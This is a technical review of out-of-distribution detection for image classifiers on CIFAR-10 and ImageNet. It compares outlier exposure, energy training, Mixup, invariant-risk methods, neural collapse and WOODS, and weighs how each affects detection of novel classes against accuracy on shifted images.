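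The full-weight rows also differ from the main results. Outlier exposure has a shifted error of 18.53% in the sweep and 27.43% in the main results, while energy training has 24.38% and 20.97%. Energy training therefore does more damage in the sweep, but outlier exposure does more in the main results. The trend within each half of the table is more trustworthy than the exact error levels or the ranking of the two methods.

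### Which corruptions suffer

Results from a single kind of noise could also mislead. Zhang and colleagues measured classification error under the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and a selection of their results shows that the damage varies by corruption.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | Energy, ImageNet-RC | Energy, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
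| Gaussian noise | 53.35 | 67.20 | 65.68 | 62.49 | 58.95 |
| Impulse noise | 44.07 | 70.93 | 56.49 | 73.01 | 52.91 |
| Glass blur | 42.35 | 81.99 | 51.96 | 73.93 | 47.25 |
| Snow | 14.39 | 22.41 | 18.57 | 21.02 | 17.70 |
| Fog | 9.61 | 11.43 | 10.56 | 11.55 | 12.23 |
| Contrast | 18.19 | 16.99 | 16.38 | 15.08 | 19.78 |
| JPEG compression | 18.61 | 21.37 | 41.25 | 22.69 | 51.31 |
| Mean of all 15 | 23.64 | 32.42 | 30.00 | 31.72 | 29.59 |

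On average, outlier training added 6 to 9 percentage points of error. Under glass blur, outlier exposure with ImageNet-RC nearly doubled the error to 82%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Outlier training made little difference under fog, and under changed contrast three of the four outlier-trained networks did slightly better than the network trained without outliers.

The choice of outlier set also has a large effect. ImageNet-RC did much more harm than TIN-597 under glass blur and impulse noise, but TIN-597 did much more harm under JPEG compression. The JPEG result also holds on CIFAR-100, where energy training raised the error from 44.93% to 73.27% with TIN-597 but only to 49.29% with ImageNet-RC.

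This pattern fits the idea that uncertainty spreads to shifted images that resemble the outliers, and it suggests that the resemblance may have little to do with objects. Compression changes fine texture but leaves a truck recognisable. If processing left similar changes in the TIN-597 images, the network can lower its penalty by giving uncertain predictions whenever those changes are present. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

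*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* describes the same kind of shortcut. In its text experiments, outliers that had not been preprocessed to resemble the ID data could contain cues that made them easy to identify, and detectors trained on them were weaker. In another of its experiments, the outliers were noisy copies of training images, and the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. Training on noisy copies also teaches the classifier to be uncertain about images from known classes, which can lower its accuracy on shifted inputs.

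### A second experiment on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues found a similar drop in accuracy with a different network and a wider range of shifts. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN-597 as the outliers and a weight of 0.5. They trained both versions for 100 epochs and averaged the results over three random seeds.

The tests of shifted accuracy used the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and two collections of photographs, CINIC-10 and STL-10. STL-10 includes monkeys, which CIFAR-10 lacks, so the STL-10 test used only the nine classes the two datasets share. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these datasets. It improved detection of most novel collections but not of MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

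The finding also holds for photographs without artificial corruption. These photographs are also relevant to the role of similarity, because STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the TIN-597 outliers. A network that learns to be uncertain about the look of shrunken ImageNet photographs would also be uncertain about many of these test images, even when they show cars and cats.

Li and colleagues, who trained their classifier from scratch, report that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, so part of the loss under shift may be because the classifier was worse in general. Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a finished classifier with the same outliers and the same weight. Its accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.17 points, but its mean error on CIFAR-10-C still rose by more than 6 points. Training from scratch may therefore make the loss under shift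 larger, but the loss also occurs with fine-tuning.

Other independent evidence is scarce, partly because papers still usually check accuracy on clean images. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) combines outlier exposure with a way of averaging network weights, and evaluates the combination on detection and ID accuracy. Its correction raises accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images from 69.94% to 72.69%, but this result doesn't show how accuracy changes under noise or blur.

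### The exception on ImageNet-200

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on full-size photographs for the ImageNet-200 experiment, using the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes as outliers. Outlier exposure barely lowered accuracy in this experiment.

| Training | Score | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 85.15 | 74.84 | 58.23 |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | 84.92 | 74.75 | 53.62 |
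| Ordinary | Energy | 85.15 | 74.84 | 51.94 |
| Energy margins | Energy | 84.14 | 73.31 | 59.73 |

The 0.09-point change in shifted accuracy after outlier exposure is well within the variation between runs. Mean error across the 15 corruptions fell from 57.9% to 57.1%.

The conflict may persist with larger images and more classes. Outlier exposure did not lower shifted accuracy on ImageNet-200, but it improved detection only slightly, reducing FPR95 by less than 5 points, compared with 35 on CIFAR-10. The weight sweep on CIFAR-10 also included a small gain in detection with no loss of shifted accuracy. Energy training made both detection and shifted accuracy worse on ImageNet-200, which is a failure of the method rather than a trade-off.

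The experiments also differ in more than scale. The novel test images for ImageNet-200 include collections chosen to be hard to distinguish from ImageNet classes, so a smaller improvement in detection is unsurprising. The ImageNet-200 outliers come from the same collection as the known classes and have the same resolution, so the network has to rely mostly on what the pictures show to tell them apart. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the outliers come from a different collection, and the network may recognise them by traces of how that collection was processed. This could explain both the large gains in detection and the large losses in accuracy under some corruptions.

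Earlier work on choosing outliers looked mainly at detection. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* found that variety matters more than quantity. With ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 78.5%. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) summarises later work that found most auxiliary outliers unhelpful or even harmful for learning the detector's boundary. An outlier set that improves detection could still lower accuracy on shifted inputs.

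The original CIFAR experiments with outlier exposure and energy training took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was also drawn. Those outliers therefore matched the known classes in source and resolution much better than ImageNet-RC or TIN-597 do. Training the same CIFAR-10 network separately with each of the three outlier sets and comparing accuracy on shifted inputs would help to separate the effect of scale from that of mismatched outliers. However, the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 because of offensive content.

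## Why training for accuracy can weaken the detection of new classes

Training on outliers to improve detection can lower accuracy on shifted images. Methods that improve accuracy can also weaken detection by changing the classifier's OOD scores, even when training includes no outliers. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images by about 4 points. With energy as the OOD score, however, the share of house-number images wrongly accepted as in-distribution rose from 35.59% to 97.33%. SharpDRO, another training method, raised shifted accuracy by almost the same amount and improved detection, so the harm depends on how a method improves accuracy.

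### Smoothed and blended labels

An ordinary label puts all the probability on one class. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit rises above the others, so training favours a wider gap between them, however large it already is. Label smoothing and Mixup use softer targets, which a finite gap can match exactly.

Label smoothing takes a fraction ε of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

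target for class k = (1 − ε) × 1{k = y} + ε/K

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. The network matches this target when the correct class's logit is log(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5 above the others, and any larger gap increases the loss.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

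Training picks λ at random for each pair. For a blend of 70% truck and 30% cat, the loss is lowest when the truck logit exceeds the cat logit by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. As a result, the network's predictions change gradually between classes. This may help with noisy images, because a small disturbance is less likely to change the predicted label.

Softer targets can harm detection by shrinking the gap between the top logit and the rest for known images but not necessarily for novel ones. When an ordinary network gives a house number an MSP of 0.99, this gap can be about 6.8. A network trained with label smoothing has a gap of only 4.5 for known images if it matches its targets. Its training does not require a smaller gap for house numbers, so known and novel images can end up with similar gaps.

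The energy score has another weakness because it depends on the overall level of the logits, which the classification loss does not control. Ordinary training tends to give known images low energy as a side effect, because it keeps raising the correct logit. With a softer target, training stops raising it once the gap between it and the other logits is large enough.

These arguments explain why known and novel inputs might become harder to separate, but not why Mixup's AUROC on house numbers fell far below chance. One conjecture is that Mixup trains the network to respond weakly to anything that looks like a blend, and a plain house number may look less like a blend than a cluttered photograph does.

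### Training across environments

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) and VREx (variance risk extrapolation) use ordinary labels. Both train a classifier on data from several environments, such as different cameras or hospitals, with the aim of making it work equally well in all of them. This is meant to help it work in a new environment too.

Let Rₑ be the average loss in environment e. VREx minimises

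average of Rₑ + β × variance of Rₑ

Suppose the losses in two environments are 0.1 and 0.5, and β is 10. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04, so the VREx total is 0.3 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.7. If both losses were 0.4, the variance would be zero and the total would fall to 0.4, even though the average loss would be higher. Training with VREx can therefore produce a network that does worse on the easier images. A higher loss on known images usually means smaller gaps between their logits.

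IRM multiplies all the logits by a number w and checks whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the loss in any environment. In its practical form it minimises

sum over e of Rₑ + λ × (derivative of Rₑ with respect to w, at w = 1)²

For cross-entropy, the derivative is the average over the environment's images of

Σₖ p(k|x) fₖ(x) − f_y(x)

This average is zero when the logits have the right overall scale for that environment, but also when all the logits are equal. A heavy penalty can therefore push the network towards weak responses to every image, including those from known classes.

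EQRM concentrates on the environments with high losses by minimising a high quantile of the losses. SharpDRO also emphasises the difficult parts of the data, and it favours network parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much. Neither method blends or softens the labels.

CIFAR-10 does not come divided into environments, so any test of these methods on it depends on how the experimenters make the division.

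### Six ways of training on CIFAR-10

Wang and Li compare these methods in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, using the same baseline results as Bai and colleagues. The covariate shift is Gaussian noise. The last three columns give FPR95, with AUROC in brackets, and all figures are percentages.

| Training | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | SVHN | LSUN-C | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
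| Ordinary | 94.84 | 75.05 | 35.59 (90.96) | 8.26 (98.35) | 52.79 (85.22) |
| Mixup | 93.30 | 79.17 | 97.33 (18.78) | 52.10 (76.66) | 58.24 (75.70) |
| IRM | 90.85 | 77.92 | 63.65 (90.70) | 36.67 (94.22) | 59.42 (87.81) |
| VREx | 91.35 | 76.90 | 55.92 (91.22) | 51.50 (91.56) | 65.45 (85.46) |
| EQRM | 92.93 | 75.71 | 51.86 (90.92) | 21.53 (96.49) | 57.18 (89.11) |
| SharpDRO | 94.91 | 79.03 | 21.24 (96.14) | 5.67 (98.71) | 42.94 (89.99) |

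Wang and Li conclude that generalisation methods improve accuracy on shifted inputs but cannot effectively separate known inputs from novel ones. SharpDRO is a clear exception, with a lower FPR95 and a higher AUROC than ordinary training on all three collections of novel images. Its accuracy on shifted inputs is within 0.14 points of Mixup's.

Mixup also fails less severely on some datasets than on SVHN. On Textures, its FPR95 is only about 5 points worse than that of ordinary training, although its AUROC is almost 10 points worse.

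Like VREx, IRM and EQRM have a much higher FPR95 on SVHN than the ordinary network but almost the same AUROC. This is probably because all three methods also lowered ID accuracy. The FPR95 threshold rejects 5% of known images. The ordinary network mislabels 5.16% of known images, while the IRM network mislabels 9.15%. Even if every image rejected for the IRM network were mislabelled, the threshold would still have to accept the remaining 4.15%. Mislabelled images often have scores typical of unfamiliar inputs, so accepting more of them requires a looser threshold, which also accepts more SVHN images.

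The table fits this explanation. Among the methods other than Mixup, FPR95 on SVHN rises as ID accuracy falls, in the order SharpDRO, ordinary training, EQRM, VREx, IRM. The order is the same on the other two collections, except that VREx and IRM swap. FPR95 has no such relationship with shifted accuracy. IRM, VREx and EQRM may therefore be worse at detection because they make the classifier less accurate on clean images, rather than because they perform better under noise.

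Five networks are too few to establish this, and the table doesn't show how much their results vary between runs. All the results also rely on a single detection score, the energy score.

### Fifty-six networks trained on ImageNet

Krumpl and colleagues offer much broader evidence on how training affects detection. All 56 of their networks are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, so differences in size or architecture cannot explain the results. The networks differ in data augmentation, adversarial training, contrastive learning and the overall training recipe, and none was optimised for detection. The team retuned the 21 detectors on validation images because the default settings usually suit ordinary training.

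The eight test collections fall into four groups:

- Near: SSB-Hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet
- Far: iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O
- Extreme: handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST)
- Synthetic: artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures

The original training recipe gives an ID accuracy of 76.19%. Up to that level, more accurate networks tend to have higher AUROC, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.) Above 76.19%, the correlation is −0.082. The correlation over the full range is 0.04, which doesn't show the rise or the later decline.

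Krumpl and colleagues report the correlation of −0.082 as statistically significant, but it is close to zero. The calculation pools many results from the same networks and detectors, and with so many results even a tiny correlation can be significant. The correlation shows that, above the baseline, higher ID accuracy no longer brings better detection on average, but it does not support a general rule that more accurate networks are worse at detection.

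The rising part comes mainly from adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small changes chosen to fool it. Robustness to these changes came with worse accuracy on clean images and worse detection. When the allowed change was raised from zero to the largest value of the same type, ID accuracy fell from 75.90% to 56.15% and the average AUROC fell from 88.90% to about 74%.

Near and above the baseline, training method affects detection much more than accuracy does. The next table gives FPR95 averaged over all detectors and test collections. Calibration error is the average difference between the network's confidence and its accuracy. All figures are percentages.

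| Training | Blends labels | ID accuracy | Calibration error | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | No | 76.19 | 3.62 | 42.05 |
| AutoAugment | No | 77.52 | 2.74 | 40.22 |
| AugMix | No | 77.63 | 1.88 | 40.78 |
| PRIME | No | 76.99 | 2.79 | 44.04 |
| RegMixup | On extra images only | 76.69 | 2.94 | 45.87 |
| NoisyMix | Yes | 77.14 | 12.92 | 50.67 |
| Mixup | Yes | 77.55 | 20.40 | 52.89 |
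| CutMix | Yes | 78.62 | 18.79 | 58.89 |
| Supervised contrastive | No | 77.37 | 6.53 | 63.43 |
| TorchVision 2 | Yes | 80.92 | 41.27 | 62.90 |

AugMix and Mixup have almost the same accuracy, but Mixup's mean FPR95 is 12 points higher. AugMix combines several altered versions of one image and keeps its label. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another and divides the label accordingly, does even worse than Mixup. RegMixup adds a loss on blended images to the ordinary loss on unblended ones, and its FPR95 is less than 4 points above the original recipe's.

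This pattern supports the argument that softer labels weaken detection. Mixup and CutMix also have high calibration errors, which fits the argument because training on blended labels should make a network less confident than its accuracy warrants. But calibration is a poor guide to detection in general. Across all 56 networks, its correlation with AUROC is only −0.17, and adversarial training accounts for most of that.

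Supervised contrastive training is a major exception, because it has the highest FPR95 in the table even though it does not blend labels. It pulls the features of images from the same class together, so its result is also evidence about whether compact features help detection.

The effect of label smoothing alone is harder to assess because TorchVision 2 combines it with Mixup, CutMix, stronger augmentation and weight averaging. TorchVision 2's poor detection could come from any of these techniques or from their combination.

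Krumpl and colleagues measured accuracy only on clean images, so their results show what can happen when developers train for ID accuracy but do not establish a trade-off with accuracy under distribution shift. The results for AugMix and PRIME are still relevant, because researchers designed both methods to improve robustness to corruptions. Neither method changed mean FPR95 by more than 2 points from the original training recipe.

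### Detectors that depend on the training recipe

FPR95 varies widely between detectors and test collections, with a standard deviation of almost 28 points for the original recipe. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the type of novel image, 10% to the training recipe and 7% to the detector. The particular combination of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, and for about a third when they left out the near collections, on which most detectors do poorly.

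How well a detector works can depend strongly on how the network was trained, and ReAct is an example. It clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. This works on ordinary networks because novel images tend to produce a few large, irregular values, while the values for known images are more even. Training with mixup or similar methods changes that pattern. The table shows FPR95 for novel images from iNaturalist.

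| Score | Original recipe | Mixup | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| ReAct | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |

ReAct nearly halves the FPR95 of the largest logit when the network is trained with the original recipe, but its FPR95 is 11 points higher than the largest logit's with TorchVision 2. A developer who chose ReAct from a benchmark of ordinary networks and then switched to TorchVision 2 would gain almost 5 points of ID accuracy, but the detector would accept almost nine in ten iNaturalist images instead of about one in six.

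SCALE, which rescales the features, also gets clearly worse as accuracy rises above the baseline. Some other detectors are much less affected. GRAM, which compares correlations between features at several layers with those seen in training, has an AUROC on average only 1.74 points lower than with the original recipe. The nearest-neighbour score is also fairly stable, and KLM, which compares the predicted probabilities with a typical pattern for each class, does not decline at all. SCALE still has the best average rank across the 56 networks, so a detector can perform well on average and fail badly with some recipes.

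For networks with heavily modified training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors that use distances or feature statistics. They also tested four vision transformers, a different type of network, which were more accurate but no better at detecting new classes. Distance-based scores again performed best. All four transformers were trained only on ImageNet, unlike the large pretrained models that developers now often fine-tune.

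### Better classifiers as better detectors

These results seem to contradict an influential earlier paper, *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), in which Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at detecting new ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found a similar relationship across many pretrained networks with MSP as the score. If this held in general, developers could improve detection just by training a more accurate classifier.

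Part of the relationship between accuracy and AUROC arises because MSP separates novel images from correctly labelled known images better than from mislabelled ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that its AUROC, averaged over the 56 networks, was 90.72% when novel images were compared with correctly labelled known images, but only 67.70% when they were compared with mislabelled ones. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80% and both figures stay the same, overall AUROC rises by 0.1 × (90.72 − 67.70) = 2.3 points, even though the detector is no better at separating novel images from either group.

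GRAM would not improve in this way, because its AUROC is almost the same on correctly labelled images (89.67%) as on mislabelled ones (89.66%). The nearest-neighbour score falls between GRAM and MSP, with AUROCs of 89.13% and 83.96%. Studies that rely on MSP, as much of the earlier work did, are therefore more likely to find a strong relationship between accuracy and detection.

However, Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and decline when they looked separately at correctly labelled and mislabelled images, so mistakes cannot account for the whole pattern.

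The studies also differed in which networks they compared, and Vaze and colleagues included different architectures. A larger or better-designed network may learn features that help with both tasks, whereas a change in the training recipe can raise accuracy without adding such features. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies each captured one part of the same rise and decline. That may be too simple, because the rise in their own data comes largely from adversarial training, whereas Vaze and colleagues compared architectures.

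A classifier that makes many mistakes is likely to be poor at detecting new classes, especially with maximum softmax probability (MSP). Once the classifier is reasonably good, further gains in accuracy are a weak guide to detection, so the developer also needs to test the chosen detector on the new network.

### Neural collapse

Training may have these effects because of how tightly it clusters the features of each class. Neural collapse is the tendency of a network's last layers to give all images of a class nearly the same features. The class averages also move into an arrangement called a simplex, in which they are equally far from their common centre and as far apart in angle as possible. Three class averages would be 120 degrees apart around that centre.

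Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, argue that neural collapse helps detection and hurts generalisation. If each known class occupies a small region, more space remains where novel inputs can be told apart from known ones. But a network that gives all dogs the same features loses the differences between breeds, which a later task may need.

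They measure collapse with a quantity called NC1. Let Σ_W be the average covariance of features within a class, and Σ_B the covariance of the class averages. For C classes,

NC1 = (1/C) × trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, a version of the inverse that also exists for singular matrices. NC1 thus measures the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, and a low value means strong collapse.

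The main evidence comes from the layers of VGG17, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet-100. Layers with stronger collapse tended to be better at detection (correlation 0.77) and worse at generalisation (correlation −0.60). Before calculating the correlations, Harun and colleagues rescaled the errors on each test collection so that the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. The correlations therefore reflect how the layers compared with one another, but not how large the differences in error were.

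Layers of one network also differ in depth as well as in collapse. Representations in later layers have been processed more and are closer to the final classification. The correlations could partly reflect these differences, so they are weaker evidence of a causal effect than an experiment that changes collapse directly.

### Separate layers for the two tasks

Harun and colleagues attempt such an experiment by using different layers for the two tasks. Their network has an encoder, which should keep varied features, followed by a projector, which should produce collapsed ones. A classifier on top of the projector predicts the labels.

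To prevent collapse in the encoder, they add a penalty to the classification loss. For a batch of N images with features scaled to unit length, z̄₁ to z̄_N, the penalty is

−(1/N) × Σₙ log(distance from z̄ₙ to its nearest neighbour in the batch)

The penalty becomes very large when two feature vectors nearly coincide, which pushes them apart. The nearest-neighbour distances estimate the entropy of the features, a measure of how widely they spread. Harun and colleagues prove that this entropy falls without limit as every class shrinks to a point, which justifies the penalty as a way to avoid complete collapse. The proof does not show that collapse improves detection or harms generalisation.

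The projector has two layers, with weights fixed in the simplex arrangement throughout training, and its output is scaled to unit length. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 encourages further collapse. In the convolutional encoders, the team replaced batch normalisation, which relies on statistics of the training batches, with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately.

The table shows results using energy as the score, averaged over eight collections of new images. Probe error measures generalisation as this study defines it. All figures except NC1 are percentages, and lower is better in the three error columns.

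| Network | Features | NC1 | ID error | Probe error | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.766 | 12.18 | 49.54 | 94.92 |
| VGG17 | New encoder | 2.175 | 15.52 | 41.85 | 87.62 |
| VGG17 | New projector | 0.393 | 12.62 | 66.36 | 65.10 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 15.38 | 49.42 | 97.40 |
| ResNet-18 | New encoder | 1.762 | 20.14 | 47.72 | 86.17 |
| ResNet-18 | New projector | 0.341 | 16.14 | 63.08 | 69.70 |
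| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.467 | 31.78 | 52.68 | 90.17 |
| ViT-Tiny | New encoder | 5.769 | 33.94 | 52.63 | 90.89 |
| ViT-Tiny | New projector | 2.748 | 32.04 | 63.53 | 83.16 |

Within each new network, the projector is better for detection and the encoder is better for the probe, as the theory predicts. Using the projector for detection and the encoder for the probe improves VGG17's detection by almost 30 points and its probe error by almost 8. For ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, probe error improves by only 0.05 points. The range of improvements that Harun and colleagues report in their summary, 1.70 to 7.69 points, does not include this result.

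The detection gains are measured against ordinary networks that perform close to chance. A detector that cannot distinguish known from novel images has an FPR95 of 95%, and these networks score between 90% and 97%. Label smoothing may have contributed to these poor scores, since all the models were trained with it, but the study does not compare networks with and without it. Even after the improvement, the VGG17 system accepts about two thirds of novel images as known.

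In other experiments on VGG17, replacing a trainable projector with the fixed one lowered FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%, and scaling the output to unit length lowered it from 68.93% to 65.10%. The entropy penalty on the encoder had a smaller effect on detection, lowering FPR95 from 67.46% to 65.10%.

The choice of normalisation had a large effect on probe error. With batch normalisation, the full method had an error of 51.96%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.54%. With group normalisation, its error was 41.85%. Much of the improvement in generalisation may therefore come from changing the normalisation, which also weakened collapse in the encoder, rather than from the entropy penalty.

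### A different meaning of generalisation

Harun and colleagues take a trained network, attach a new classifier called a probe to its features, train the probe on labelled images of new classes, and test it on more images of those classes. The images come from eight collections, including flowers, aircraft, pets and 200 species of bird. This procedure, usually called transfer learning, does not measure accuracy on known classes in new conditions. Harun and colleagues acknowledge that their problem differs from the one that Bai and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wang and Li study.

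Distinguishing new classes and recognising known classes in new conditions can require opposite features. A probe that distinguishes bird species needs details that the original classifier could ignore, whereas a classifier labelling a car in snow should ignore the snow. Collapse could help with the car if it brought the image's features close to the average for ordinary cars. If the snow moved those features towards the average for trucks, collapse might make the classifier more confident in the wrong label. The correlation of −0.60 does not show which of these happens.

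The proposed remedy also does not separate detection from classification under covariate shift. The system assigns labels using the full network, including the collapsed projector, and uses the encoder alone only when someone trains a new probe. The label for the snowy car and the OOD score would therefore still depend on the same features. ID error also rose slightly in all three networks, by 0.26 to 0.76 points.

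The detection results are more directly relevant because they concern images meant to come from new classes. However, one of the eight collections, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, some of which may be among the 100 classes used in training. If so, rejecting a painting of a known class would be scored as correct, even though the painting shows a covariate shift rather than a new class.

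The study supports the more general idea that different layers can suit different tasks. A test of whether using different layers also removes the conflict between accuracy on shifted data and detection would have to measure accuracy on corrupted images and detection of novel classes, with a classifier that uses the encoder's features.

### Two kinds of compression

Krumpl and colleagues compared the original ImageNet training recipe with Mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2, and found that features became more compressed as detection got worse. This seems to contradict Harun and colleagues, who credit compact features with better detection.

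The two studies measure compression differently. Krumpl and colleagues report the total variance of the features, which combines the spread within classes and the spread between class averages. NC1 is a ratio of these two spreads. An example with one feature and two equally large classes shows the difference. At first the class averages are −10 and 10, and the standard deviation within each class is 5.

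| Change | Variance within classes | Variance between classes | NC1 | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 100 | 0.125 | 125 |
| Each class shrinks around its average | 1 | 100 | 0.005 | 101 |
| All features shrink to a tenth | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.25 |

Shrinking each class separately makes the known classes more compact while keeping them far apart. Shrinking all the features together reduces total variance by 99% but leaves NC1 unchanged. Mixup could therefore compress the features in a way that hurts detection, and the projector in a way that helps.

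This reading removes the logical contradiction, but neither study confirms it. Krumpl and colleagues do not report NC1, so it is unclear whether Mixup increased or reduced collapse within classes. Harun and colleagues do not report total variance.

Overall shrinkage does not necessarily harm detection. If the features of known and novel images all shrink by the same factor, then, ignoring the constant terms, the logits shrink by that factor too, and the largest logit ranks the images exactly as before. Detection gets worse only if known and novel images become more alike relative to their spread. Krumpl and colleagues found more overlap between the largest logits of known and novel images, so something besides uniform shrinkage must have happened.

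They also found that Mixup and CutMix reduced the number of effective directions in which the features vary. This could leave fewer ways for a novel image to differ from known ones. Perfect collapse would spread ImageNet's 1,000 class averages evenly over 999 directions, so losing directions might even mean moving away from the simplex. The study reports these values only relative to TorchVision 2, so it is impossible to tell how close any network is to the simplex.

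The results of Harun and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that collapse within classes improves detection. On VGG17, the ordinary network is more collapsed than the new encoder, with an NC1 of 0.766 against 2.175, but it detects worse, with an FPR95 of 94.92% against 87.62%. The same is true on ResNet-18. On ViT-Tiny, the new projector is slightly less collapsed than the ordinary network and detects better. Widening the VGG17 projector also strengthened collapse, lowering NC1 from 0.393 to 0.320, but worsened detection, raising FPR95 from 65.10% to 69.73%. The relationship between collapse and detection within one network therefore does not reliably hold between networks.

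Results from label smoothing and supervised contrastive training also suggest that compact classes are not enough for good detection, though neither result isolates the effect of collapse. Harun and colleagues use label smoothing because earlier work found that it strengthens collapse, yet TorchVision 2 includes it and detects poorly with most scores. Supervised contrastive training is designed to pull the images of each class together, and it had the highest mean FPR95 among the ImageNet recipes in the earlier table.

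The choice of detector may explain part of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues use only the energy score, while Krumpl and colleagues found that compressed features harmed ReAct and the largest-logit score much more than scores based on distances or feature statistics. One could test the proposed distinction directly by computing NC1 and total variance for the 56 ImageNet networks and comparing each measure with the results of every detector.

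## Energy margins and unlabelled deployment data

Outliers collected in advance may not resemble the inputs a classifier receives in deployment. Deployment inputs are a better match, but they are unlabelled. WOODS and SCONE both continue training a classifier on such inputs. They differ mainly in how low the energy of most known images must be. Lowering this limit from 0 to −10 raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 53% to 85%, but also made the detector wrongly accept five times as many images of house numbers.

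### What the wild data contain

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, designed WOODS for a pool of unlabelled images that mixes known classes with novel ones. Bai and colleagues added a third ingredient, known classes under covariate shift:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) × P_in + π_c × P_covariate + π_s × P_semantic

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the share of covariate-shifted images in the pool (π_c) is 0.5 and the share of novel-class images (π_s) is 0.1. The caption of the main results swaps the two shares, but the results match those given elsewhere for π_c = 0.5. Each training step uses 128 labelled images and 128 from the pool. The labelled images come from half of the CIFAR-10 training set, and the other half goes into the pool. Wang and Li use the same mixture for a graph-based method.

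Nothing in the pool marks which of the three groups an image belongs to.

### Training a detector without labelled outliers

WOODS rejects an image when its energy is above zero. Training looks for network weights that

minimise the share of wild images with E(x) ≤ 0

subject to two constraints. At most 5% of the labelled images may have energy above zero, and the classification loss on labelled images may not exceed twice that of the original network.

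With only clean and novel images in the pool, this works even though the pool is impure. If π is the share of novel images,

wild images accepted = (1 − π) × clean images accepted + π × novel images accepted

where each quantity is a fraction of its own group. The network must keep accepting about 95% of clean images, so the only way to lower the total much further is to reject novel ones. For two classes, Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the detector approaches the best one available to the network as the data grow. The error term in their bound is proportional to 1/π, so rarer novel classes require more data.

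Counting images above and below a threshold gives no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces each count with a smooth sigmoid function. It also turns the constraints into penalties and raises their weight after any epoch in which the network clearly violates them.

The constraints improve detection and help preserve ID accuracy. On CIFAR-100, with novel images making up 10% of the pool, WOODS had an average FPR95 of 11.53%, compared with 18.89% for outlier exposure, which treats every wild image as an outlier. Outlier exposure also lost 3 more points of ID accuracy.

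### How noisy images end up on the wrong side

Adding noisy images changes what the objective rewards. With the shares used by Bai and colleagues,

wild images accepted = 0.4 × clean accepted + 0.5 × noisy accepted + 0.1 × novel accepted

No constraint limits how many noisy images the detector can reject. An ideal detector would accept all clean and noisy images and reject all novel ones, scoring 0.90. A detector that also rejected every noisy image and 5% of the clean ones would score 0.38, which is much better by this measure. Rejecting all the noisy images improves the score five times as much as rejecting all the novel ones. The trained WOODS detector accepted 41.5% of the pool, close to the 38% minimum.

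This harms classification because energy depends on the logits. Energy is above zero only when the exponentiated logits sum to less than 1, so ten equal logits would each have to be below −2.30. As in energy training on outliers, gradient descent lowers the largest logit most. For a noisy image of a truck, that is often the truck logit, and because the image is unlabelled, no classification loss raises it again.

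Bai and colleagues varied the share of noisy images while keeping house numbers at 10% of the pool. All figures are percentages.

| Noisy images in the pool | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS: shifted accuracy | 76.44 | 73.65 | 65.55 | 52.76 | 52.84 |
| WOODS: FPR95 | 1.18 | 1.47 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 1.80 |

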